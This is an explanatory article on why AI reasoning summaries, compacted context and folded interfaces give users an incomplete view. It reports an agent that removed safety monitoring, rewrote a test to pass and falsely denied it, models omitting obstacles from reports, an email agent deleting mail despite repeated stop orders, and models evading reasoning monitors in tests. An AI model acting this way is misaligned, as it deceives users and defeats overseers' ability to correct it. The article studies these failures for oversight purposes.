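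Early results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this could change if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they detected that they were being monitored.

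By September, that ability had increased sharply. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its reasoning text better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to change its reasoning in a specified way and counting how often it does so. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A high score means that a monitor has less reason to assume the text is a byproduct of solving the problem, because the model can also change it to follow an instruction.

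Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning simply because OpenAI told it that the reasoning was being monitored. In some simulated attacks that succeeded at the highest reasoning settings, the model wrote no reasoning tokens and only made tool calls, so a monitor would have had nothing else to read.

Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which the company told it to do so. These tests show what the model can do but don't measure how often it misleads people in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though any misbehavior could still be hard to catch.

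The reasoning also remained useful in practice. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra's reasoning often acknowledged the limits of its task before Astra went beyond them. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organization Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

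OpenAI's next major release continued the decline. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### What the November 2026 study found

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for the causes of this trend in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10. They used two proxies for monitorability instead of measuring it directly. One was the control over reasoning text described above, and the other was how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can do more without text, a monitor reading the text may see less of the work.

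Models got better at doing tasks without written reasoning as base models, the versions produced by the first and largest stage of training before the company teaches them to act as assistants, got better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of its internal calculations, also improved this ability. Control over the reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, and with training on text written by other models.

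The first of these findings may be the hardest for a provider to act on. Better prediction is one of the main things companies want from a base model, so avoiding the effect would mean giving up some general ability. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

They also call their two proxies imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. A model's ability to change its reasoning text also does not show that it intends to deceive anyone. The study gives good reasons to expect a decline, but the Astra tests are stronger evidence that one has happened, because they include attempts to catch the model misbehaving.

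Cost may also push providers toward shorter reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power to answer, and a provider handling millions of requests would pay for the extra text each time.

### Reasoning outside text

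Most language models make a fixed series of internal calculations before producing each token. To work through a longer problem, a model can write an intermediate result and then use it as input for the next token. A model with recurrent depth can also repeat some of its calculations before it writes anything. The intermediate results of this repetition are lists of numbers, which a person cannot read as sentences.

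The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI had used such a technique in Astra. The report alarmed several safety researchers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch article in which Greenblatt worries that companies will extend the technique until models reason "entirely or almost entirely" outside text. TechCrunch also noted that Astra's use of the technique was reportedly limited.

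Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". According to Infobae, he did not explain what was wrong with it or deny that OpenAI had used the technique. He has also said that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of the company's research.

OpenAI has disputed the press report about Astra without clearly denying it, and there is no public measure of how much of Astra's reasoning takes place outside text. The fall in monitorability is better established, because OpenAI measured it and published the results. The system card reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease alone does not show that recurrent depth caused it.

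The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. This makes the researchers' concern more plausible, but it does not show that such a change was the main cause of Astra's decline. If part of the work never becomes text, people who see only summaries will miss that part, even if the summaries cover the text perfectly.

### Asking the assistant afterwards

When the shop owner asks the assistant how it reached its answer, the model generates a new response from whatever is in its context. That context may no longer include the earlier reasoning, because some models lose it when the user sends a new message, and switching models can erase it. The model would then have her question, its own answer and perhaps the search results. It could write a plausible explanation from these without access to the earlier reasoning.

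If the earlier reasoning is still in the context, the model can use it to explain its answer. But the explanation may omit parts of that reasoning, and it will probably also omit any influence on the answer that the reasoning left out.

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compared a model's later account of its work with its internal workings. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two sets of calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, the other determined its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

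The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were both correct, but the explanation did not describe the calculation the researchers found. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from human-written text, and learned to add separately. The tracing method uses a simplified substitute for parts of the model, so its picture of the internal calculation is approximate. One sum on one older model also cannot show how often later models' explanations are wrong. It does show that a model can perform a task and explain it convincingly without the explanation matching what it did.

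A later account can also be wrong about actions, which are much easier to check. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* describes an incident at OpenAI on October 6, 2026. A developer asked GPT-6 Astra to copy a procedure from a reference program into existing code. The reference program had no safety monitoring, and Astra removed the monitoring from the developer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence.

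Astra reported that it had finished the work and did not mention the monitoring. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitoring, Astra said it had not. OpenAI called this answer untrue. Astra had considered the protection of the monitoring while it worked, but had interpreted the task as permission to remove it. The raw reasoning was therefore a better guide to what happened than Astra's answer. The developer could also discover the removal by comparing the old and new code.

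Models may leave out bad news more often than they make false denials. OpenAI reports, in material quoted by thezvi, that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Follow-up questions can still help someone who can see the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. A user who asks the same questions receives only the replies, perhaps with a summary, so this result is more useful to the provider than to the shop owner.

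### What people do with displayed reasoning

Reasoning text that matches the model's work is still of little use if readers cannot find the errors in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find them by showing reasoning in which the researchers controlled the errors. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more found fewer errors.

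Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Readers tended to assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down. This is a particular problem for summaries, which leave out steps on purpose. If the shop owner's summary moves straight from the notice period to "March", she cannot tell whether the summary omits a step or the model never took it.

Presenting the reasoning more clearly may not help people judge answers much better. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning with two visual layouts of the same material, and asked people whether answers were correct. They were right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 of 18 with one layout and 16 of 18 with the other. Confidence was high in all three groups. The questions were easy to check, so the study had little chance of finding a large difference in accuracy.

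Most participants said they trusted the answer more once they understood the reasoning, though some became more doubtful when the text showed repeated hesitation and self-checking. The added trust is sensible if the reasoning is faithful and sound, but the participants could not tell from the text whether it was faithful.

In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's reasoning said that long traces were repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier point. Some checked the initial plan, while others checked the key assumptions. Several ended up searching the web or relying on what they already knew. A summary might reduce the overload, but it would also remove the material they were trying to inspect.

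AI systems that check reasoning can have a similar weakness. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight AI monitors look for faulty reasoning, with and without a trusted copy of the correct answer. The monitors' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching faulty reasoning and clearing sound reasoning, rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it.

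Giving monitors the correct answer raised the share of errors they caught by about 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the final answer was right and the reasoning contained an error. The monitors seem to have used the correct answer mainly to check the final answer.

When Yeadon and colleagues then gave monitors a false reference answer for sound reasoning, the monitors flagged the reasoning as faulty 58 percentage points more often. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle. The monitors were machines, so these numbers do not apply to human readers, but the people in *Critical or Compliant?* also let the conclusion affect their judgment of the reasoning.

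The human studies provide stronger evidence that displayed reasoning affects people's confidence than that it helps them find errors. They cannot settle whether it helps, because no experiment seems to have compared people who see the reasoning with people who see only the answer, using mistakes that are hard to find. Until someone runs one, providers and developers have little basis for claiming that reasoning summaries help users catch errors.

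### What a reader may infer from a summary

A summary is most useful when the reader can check it against something else. If the summary shows that the model's reasoning assumed the shop owner wanted to sublet her shop, she knows what she meant and can correct that assumption. Even if the summary is slightly wrong, rewriting an unclear question does little harm. If the summary mentions clause 14, she can read that clause in the lease.

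She can infer much less from what the summary omits. If it does not mention her unpaid rent, the model may have ignored the note, or considered it in a passage the summary left out. The note may also have influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning. She cannot tell from the summary which of these happened, and asking the assistant would not reliably settle it either.

A detailed summary is not a reason to trust the answer more. It may show that the model wrote a lot about the lease, but not that what it wrote was sound or that the answer depended on it. For an expensive decision, such as giving notice on a shop, the lease's clauses are much better evidence.

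A better way to find out whether something affects the answers is to compare answers with and without it. To test the stored note about rent, the firm can send the same questions many times with the note and many times without it. It needs repeated runs because a model can answer the same question differently by chance. The comparison would show whether the note made a difference, though not how the model used it, and the firm could run it without seeing any of the model's reasoning.

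## Context that users cannot inspect

A mistake in a model's hidden context can affect every later answer, whereas a mistake in its hidden reasoning usually affects only one. The legal software firm's program sends the stored note about the shop owner's overdue rent with each request. If she has since paid it and nobody has updated the note, the assistant will keep advising her as if she still owed the money.

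The condensed record that replaces a long conversation can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that Claude works from this record as if it were the original conversation. If the record omits something, Claude lacks that information for every later answer.

The shop owner would have trouble noticing, because compaction changes what the model receives but not what her chat window shows. She can still scroll up and read an instruction that the model no longer has.

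Unless another date is given, the compaction settings described here are those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides as of November 2026.

### Compaction, step by step

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason to shorten a conversation, which is that the quality of the answers falls as it grows. Compaction usually has four steps:

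1. The conversation reaches a set length, or the developer's program requests compaction. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the default trigger on its API was 150,000 tokens.
2. A model writes a condensed record of the conversation so far.
3. The API or the developer's program removes the older turns and puts the record in their place.
4. The model continues from the record and any turns that remain.

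In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a record of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens replaces a conversation of nearly 100,000. If the task goes on long enough, the model later condenses the record along with whatever came after it.

The provider's instructions partly determine what the record keeps. In May 2026, Anthropic's default instructions were for Claude to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." They did not mention restrictions set by the user. Anthropic's software library for developers includes longer instructions that do cover the user's constraints and preferences, and any promises made to the user.

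*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated for Claude Sonnet 5.5, has Claude process five customer-support tickets and prints each record Claude writes. The first record includes a customer's invalid tracking number in full, but the second has only the phrase "tracking number reported invalid" in its place. Claude had finished that ticket, so the loss did no harm, but it could just as easily have lost a number it still needed. *The Compaction Strategy That Summarized Away the User's Original Question* (2026), a blog post, advises developers to store such values separately if a tool has to look them up exactly as the user typed them.

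A record can also add information the user never gave. In another of Navid's examples, a user asks three questions about the programming language Python. The record describes the user as apparently a learner and includes an instruction to avoid unexplained jargon, although the user had said nothing about either. The sample program then inserts the record as a user message, so the model receives its own guess as if the user had written it.

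### Who can read the record

OpenAI returns the record as an encrypted item. According to OpenAI's guide, the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's program stores the item and sends it back without reading it, as it does with an encrypted reasoning block.

An earlier edition of the guide, which a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that compaction kept every user message verbatim and put only the model's messages, tool activity and reasoning into the encrypted item. The November guide says only that OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint "can" return some items from the earlier conversation. For automatic compaction, it says that developers who send the history themselves may drop everything before the latest encrypted item. If they do, a user's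 early instruction may exist only inside that item.

In the forum thread, one developer asked the model about information that had gone into the encrypted item and got a completely accurate answer. Another recommended compacting only the oldest turns, because developers "cannot observe the quality delivered". One correct answer is weak evidence, but questioning the model is the main way to test a record that developers cannot read.

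Anthropic's compaction block contains a summary in ordinary text. The company's May 2026 guide shows an example, and Navid's updated tutorial prints two from Sonnet 5.5. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, described the same kind of block in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, the text field is empty if compaction failed. These examples don't establish that the summary is readable on every Claude model and cloud platform, so a developer should print one block before depending on it.

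The firm can read the block, but according to Navid's tutorial, the program must send it back unmodified. If the firm found a mistake, it could add a message correcting it or replace the block with its own summary.

*Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from April, describes Claude Code's summary as one that users can inspect and influence. In other products, users may not learn that compaction has happened. The proposal *session compaction*, by benbrandt, concerns the Agent Client Protocol, a shared format that lets AI agents work inside different editing programs. Before the change, agents had no standard way to report compaction, so they either did not report it or did so in an ordinary chat message.

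The new format lets the editing program mark where compaction began and ended and show a summary if one is available. However, benbrandt advises agents to omit the summary if it could reveal context the user could not otherwise see. Even when the summary appears, it may be only part of what the model received, because the full replacement can include a developer's hidden instructions and encrypted data.

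### What a developer can change

The table shows the main controls at the two companies.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compact at a chosen length | Yes | Yes |
| Compact on request | Yes | Yes |
| Read the record | Yes, in the published examples | No |
| Replace the summarizing prompt | Yes | An earlier guide allowed extra instructions for the separate endpoint |
| Keep recent turns word for word | Yes | Some items may remain; the developer can also compact only older turns |
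| Use the developer's own summarizer | Yes | Yes |

At Anthropic, a custom prompt completely replaces the default, so it can make things worse if the developer leaves something out. Navid's sample prompt for support tickets covers completed tickets, progress and next steps, but has no instruction to keep a customer's request such as "don't email me".

Writing its own summarizer gives the firm the most control, since it can read and correct the summary before the model sees it. But on Claude models that tie reasoning to the conversation before it, any recent turns the firm keeps will lose their reasoning. Anthropic's on-demand compaction can preserve that reasoning under certain conditions, so the firm may have to choose between a summary it can edit and reasoning the model can continue to use.

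Developers can also shorten a conversation without summarizing it. Anthropic can delete tool results, starting with the oldest, and leave a placeholder so Claude can see that something was there. By default, this begins at 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The deletion happens on Anthropic's server, so the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete even though Claude receives less. Anthropic's response includes the number of results removed.

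### "Never delete files without asking"

Suppose the shop owner asks the assistant to sort a folder of several hundred scanned leases, letters and invoices. At turn 3 she writes, "Never delete files without asking." The assistant follows the rule for an hour. At turn 80 the conversation becomes too long, which triggers compaction.

| Method | What may happen to her rule | What the firm can check |
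|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automatic | It may survive only inside the encrypted item | That compaction happened, but not what the item includes |
| OpenAI, separate endpoint | Her message may come back word for word | Whether the message is there, but not what the encrypted item adds |
| Anthropic's compaction | The summary may include it, reword it or leave it out | The summary, by searching it for the rule |
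| The firm's own summarizer | The firm can copy it into the new record | The whole record, before the model uses it |
| Anthropic's deletion of old tool results | It stays, because it is in a user message | How many tool results went |

The shop owner sees none of this unless the firm chooses to show it. She might notice a pause at turn 80. If the rule is gone, the first clear sign could be a missing file.

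When Anthropic compacts a conversation automatically at a set length, Claude normally carries on in the same response, so it may ask the firm's program to delete something before the program can read the summary. Anthropic offers a setting that pauses after the summary so that the program can restore recent messages or add instructions. With on-demand compaction, the program receives the summary before it makes its next request.

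She could test the assistant by asking, "What have I told you about deleting files?" The question doesn't contain the rule, so a correct answer would suggest that the rule survived compaction. Repeating the rule whenever the job has run for a long time would be simpler, but she would have to know that compaction exists.

The firm can enforce the rule more reliably because its program runs the tools and can refuse to delete any file until the shop owner presses a button. The rule then holds regardless of what is in the model's context. The firm could also put the rule in its system prompt, which it sends with each request, but this works only if the model obeys it.

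### A rule lost in a real inbox

Something very similar happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. In early 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a person's accounts and files. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue writes that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost her instruction to wait.

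The agent began deleting old email. Yue's screenshot shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. The agent wrote in one of its notes that it should keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is Yue's account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had not yet worked that part out. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Perhaps it did not read new messages until it finished what it was doing, which would be a separate fault.

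### How much compaction drops

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) has since measured this kind of loss for "side constraints", its term for instructions about how a task should proceed that continue to apply in later turns. In its opening example, which closely resembles Yue's case, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act yet. Compaction turns this into a task of deleting promotional email and spam, and the agent deletes ten messages without approval.

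*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests how well compactors, which summarize earlier context, preserve user constraints. The tests cover conversations, tool use and long research tasks, and include constraints that people gave to coding agents. On average, the compactors kept only 17% of the constraints, and performance was usually worse than with no compaction. When a separate step first extracted the constraints and stored them outside the summary, most were kept.

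A low average like this seems inconsistent with how well agents do on long tasks, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) offers an explanation. Forcing compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed standard test scores for models that can take in a million tokens. But in real sessions between people and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

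A requirement to build something tends to leave traces in the code and in the summary's list of next steps. But a prohibition like "never delete files" may appear in only one sentence, and an agent can finish the task while violating it. Developers who judge compaction by whether the agent finished the task will therefore miss the losses that users are most likely to object to.

Repeated compaction causes more safety rules to be lost. According to a summary from the training site DAIR.AI, *What Compaction Destroys* found that 53% of safety rules in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 survived one compaction and 10% survived five. If every round had kept 53%, only about 4% would have remained after five, so rules that survived the first round were somewhat more likely to survive later ones. These figures cover only one combination of program and model. The summary suggests that rules are lost because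 compaction shortens them at the same rate as routine notes, even though a rule needs its exact wording.

Researchers disagree about how to keep constraints from being lost when context is summarized. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarizing them did, at lower cost, and takes this as a sign that rewriting causes the loss. But the comparison counted solved tasks, a measure that hides such losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that nothing it tried consistently beat the model's ordinary summary. One alternative it tried was saving the full conversation to a file that the agent could consult, but an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it there.

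Compaction can also vary from one run to the next. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that models have difficulty writing summaries of predictable length and content as the context grows. Even if the firm tests its assistant once and finds that the summary kept the deletion rule, a later summary may omit it.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Compaction affects one conversation or task, while stored memory carries information into new ones. Stored memory can be a list of short notes or a profile that a model writes from many conversations.

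In 2025, ChatGPT users could open a list of "saved memories" and delete individual entries. That April, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally. Users could turn this off, but they did not get a complete list of what ChatGPT had inferred about them. Anthropic's memory for paying Claude users, released in October 2025, gave them a written summary that they could read, edit and export.

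In May 2025, the less visible kind of memory affected a picture Willison requested from ChatGPT. He uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay in the background because it had used his location from earlier conversations. With a carefully worded prompt, he got ChatGPT to print a detailed profile of his interests and habits. He objected that he could no longer control what went into the model's context, which matters to him because he tests models by comparing their answers.

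A user can easily spot a sign in a picture, but would have nothing to notice if the same profile made legal advice more cautious or led the system to recommend a more expensive product.

Memory can also lose the conditions attached to a fact. The shop owner might give the assistant her landlord's email address for use only in a draft. A later cleanup of the memory could keep the address but drop the limit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with what it authorized eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

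The outdated note about her rent is another known problem. The same paper reports that when facts changed, systems that only added new memories did worse than systems with no memory, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. So when she pays, the firm should replace the old note, because adding "rent now paid" beneath it would leave the model with both.

The shop owner depends on the firm for a way to view, correct or export memory that the firm itself keeps, apart from any legal right to a copy. An export would show her what the firm had stored, but not which notes the program sent with a particular question, so she would not know which one had influenced an answer.

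### System prompts and inserted messages

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. These do not cover the API, where developers write their own prompts. xAI began publishing prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change to the prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. At the time, OpenAI and Google had no comparable practice for ChatGPT and Gemini.

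The Claude Opus 5 prompt shows why publishing prompts is useful. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic tells Claude about events involving export controls that occurred after its training data ended. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the facts if asked, withhold its opinions and direct people to a linked statement for more. Readers of the prompt can see that Claude's information about these events comes only from Anthropic's notice. Someone who had not seen the prompt might assume that the answer drew on many independent sources.

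Even when a provider publishes its prompt, the provider or a developer can insert more messages partway through a conversation, and users rarely see them. For example, if the developer has turned on Anthropic's memory tool, Anthropic automatically warns Claude to save important information when old tool results are about to be removed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes the institute's software, which gives a similar warning before compaction shortens the conversation the model receives. The software keeps the full conversation for whoever is running the test.

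These warnings are mostly routine, but others can change how the assistant treats the user. In late 2025, Anthropic told Claude in its published prompt to expect several kinds of reminder, on subjects including cybersecurity, copyright and ethics. Anthropic attached one of them to the end of the user's own message in long conversations, where Claude might forget its instructions. Some users had complained that summer of a sudden change in Claude's tone after many turns. Users could read about these reminders in the prompt, but the app did not show when one had been added.

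The prompt also warned Claude that users can fake reminders from Anthropic. This is a risk if genuine and fake reminders appear in the same place, and it is a reason to mark genuine ones clearly, at least for the model. Showing the user a small notice would not make a fake easier to write.

### When the provider changes the model

Sometimes the provider replaces the model partway through a conversation. OpenAI added an automatic router to ChatGPT to do this when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, choosing between faster and slower models. The router failed on the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

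A sharper dispute began in late September, when people who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that some emotional messages got answers in a different style. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety system that could send individual sensitive messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

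OpenAI had announced at the beginning of September that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, but it did not announce each switch as it happened. Many of those who complained were paying customers who had picked a model by name and felt that OpenAI had overruled them without saying so. OpenAI wanted to give more careful answers to people in distress. That justifies switching models, but it does not obviously justify still showing the name of the model the user chose.

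Disclosing a model switch only when users ask works poorly, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. The answer also comes from the model, which can reliably identify itself only if its training or context includes that information.

An automatic switch to another model can erase the earlier reasoning, just as a switch made by the developer can. The user may then get an answer from a different model that lacks part of the earlier work.

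### Declining to reveal and denying

A user who suspects hidden instructions can ask the assistant about them. Both companies have published rules for how it should reply.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows developers to keep their instructions private. The assistant may refuse to confirm or deny the details, but it should not lie about them. The February 2025 edition made one exception, which let the assistant lie about whether it was honoring an implied request for confidentiality. Anthropic's constitution, its 2026 document on how Claude should behave, also lets Claude decline to reveal a system prompt or which model a product uses, but does not let it deny being Claude. Its honesty rules forbid false statements and true ones chosen to mislead.

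The legal software firm uses its assistant's system prompt to tell the model to mention the firm's paid review service. Suppose the firm adds, "Keep these instructions confidential," and the shop owner asks the assistant, "Were you told to recommend that service?"

Suppose someone has told a model to recommend a service, and a user asks the model whether it was told to. Under both Anthropic's rules and the Model Spec, the model may answer "I can't discuss my instructions," but "No" would be a lie. "I suggested it because your lease is complicated" is harder to judge, because it could be true but encourages the user to think that nobody told the model to recommend the service. It should count as deception under Anthropic's rules. It is also hard to defend under the Model Spec, which warns against misleading users by withholding something important.

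If the assistant says "no" when it has no such instruction and refuses to answer only when it has one, users can infer the instruction from a refusal. To keep the secret without lying, it would have to refuse every question of this kind, even when it could truthfully say "no". The firm could avoid the problem by telling customers that the assistant promotes the firm's services, and it could still keep the rest of the prompt private.

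Suppose she asks, "Did the firm tell you to keep anything from me?" The February 2025 exception might have allowed a false "no", on the theory that admitting to a secret partly reveals it. That theory is weak when the secret is a sales instruction. She is deciding how far to trust legal advice, and if the answer were "I have instructions that I can't share", she would know to be careful without learning what the instructions say.

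Rules against lying don't prevent a model from making false statements about context it has lost. If compaction removed a user's rule about deleting files, the assistant might sincerely tell her, "You never gave me a rule about that." A model that can see it is working from a condensed record should instead say that it has no record of such a rule and that part of the conversation is missing, so that she knows to repeat it.

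## How interface defaults hide content that is technically available

Much of what an assistant produces reaches the user's device in readable form, but the app shows a heading, a count or a button in its place. Users can open this content with a click or a key press, whereas they usually cannot open a system prompt or an encrypted compaction record. How likely they are to see the hidden content depends on the default setting, how well the visible text describes it, and whether they have any reason to look.

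Apps put content out of view in several places:

- A collapsed code block shows a title or the first few lines until the reader expands it.
- Folded tool output replaces the details of an agent's actions with a short line such as "Read 3 files".
- Some products put the reasoning summary behind a click, so a user may miss it even when the developer has requested one.
- An approval request, in which an agent asks permission to act, may show only the beginning of a long command.

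### The deletion on line 140

Suppose the shop owner asks an assistant for a script, which is a small program, to organize the folder where she keeps leases and invoices. The assistant writes, "This script tidies your folder," and puts 200 lines of code in a collapsed block underneath. Line 140 reads:

`find ./backups -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

On a Mac or Linux computer, this deletes every file in the "backups" folder that is more than about a month old. The files do not go to the trash.

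Someone who reads only the message will think the script just sorts files. That does no harm if they never run it. But if the assistant is an agent that runs the script itself, the user loses the backups without having opened or run the code.

Someone who opens the block could find the deletion, but they would have to scroll a long way and know what the line means. Even among professional developers, 51% of the 203 surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code written by agents.

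Someone who copies the script without opening it is at the greatest risk. A copy button normally copies all 200 lines, including those the screen never displayed, so this person runs the deletion with only the sentence about tidying as a description of what the script does.

Suppose the assistant had written above the block, "Running this code permanently deletes backups more than 30 days old. Removing line 140 would keep them."

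| What the person does | With "This script tidies your folder" | With the warning above the block |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the message | Thinks the script just sorts files | Knows that it deletes backups |
| Opens the block | May or may not find the deletion | Knows which line to check |
| Copies it unopened | Deletes the backups unknowingly | Can remove the line first, or accept the loss |

Some people will skip the warning too, but it will at least be visible to everyone. A comment inside the code, where programmers often put such warnings, wouldn't help here because the fold hides it as well. Better still, the assistant could leave out the deletion, since she asked for a tidy folder, and offer to remove old backups as a separate step.

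### The designers' case for folding

Folding has advantages, and some users ask for it. In the forum post *About the code snippets in Google AI Studio*, a user complains that when Gemini returns code for several files, he has to scroll back to the top of the conversation to read the explanation. He wanted the code collapsed by default and wrote a small program to do it. thezvi reports in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8* that Anthropic has since added a "focus" mode to Claude Code that shows only final results. Users have to switch this mode on, so they know that some output is hidden.

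The argument for hiding detail by default is stronger for agents that work for a long time. bcherny, explaining the design of Claude Code, wrote that it could run unattended for less than 30 seconds when it first came out. By early 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Showing every action would make the few that matter hard to find, especially in a terminal, which displays only text in a single font size. His team therefore follows "progressive disclosure", showing the most relevant information first and letting people open the rest.

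Hiding details behind a summary line works when the details are routine and the summary would alert the reader if they weren't. "Sorted 214 invoices into folders by year" is probably enough for a shop owner, because she can check the folders. "Ran a script" is not enough if the script deleted something. She also needs to be able to open the details while she can still act on them.

Designing software that recognizes what is routine is difficult. Amplifying, which examined Claude Code's source code after it leaked in March 2026, found a "collapse allowlist" of 489 tool names. A tool's name is a reasonable clue, since a search tool rarely destroys anything, but the name doesn't indicate whether a particular search went through the wrong customer's files.

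### Claude Code's file names

Until February 2026, Claude Code listed each file that Claude read. In an example from Tessl, a company that makes software for managing agents' skills, the display names three files and gives the number of lines Claude read in each. An update then replaced these lists with a single line giving the number of files, and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details.

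Many of the users who objected wanted to catch Claude going the wrong way, not to inspect everything it did. In the discussion under bcherny's explanation, steinnes wrote that seeing the file names had often let him interrupt and add context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another commenter, btown, a chief technology officer, pointed out that in a large business, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different systems. He wanted to see in the first three seconds that Claude was looking in the right place and then turn to other work, which a record he could open later would not have let him do.

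Others asked what the count was for. If the screen shows "Read 2 files", the user can't tell whether those were the right files. When one person suggested that the program might as well show a spinner, bcherny replied that it was a balance and his team did not want to hide everything. He did not explain how the number would help anyone redirect the model.

Anthropic restored the file names, but under "verbose mode", a setting many users misunderstood. Verbose mode had previously shown much more detail, but the team changed it to show file paths and moved the fuller output behind another shortcut. In the discussion, adastra22 wrote, "We don’t want verbose mode," and asked only for the paths. Another user replied that verbose mode showed exactly that as of version 2.1.39. adastra22 also had scripts that relied on the old verbose output, and the change had broken them. bcherny conceded that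 "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it".

Users already had the setting they were asking for, but they expected something else from its name. A separate switch labeled "Show file paths" would have been easier to find and would have left the old verbose mode unchanged.

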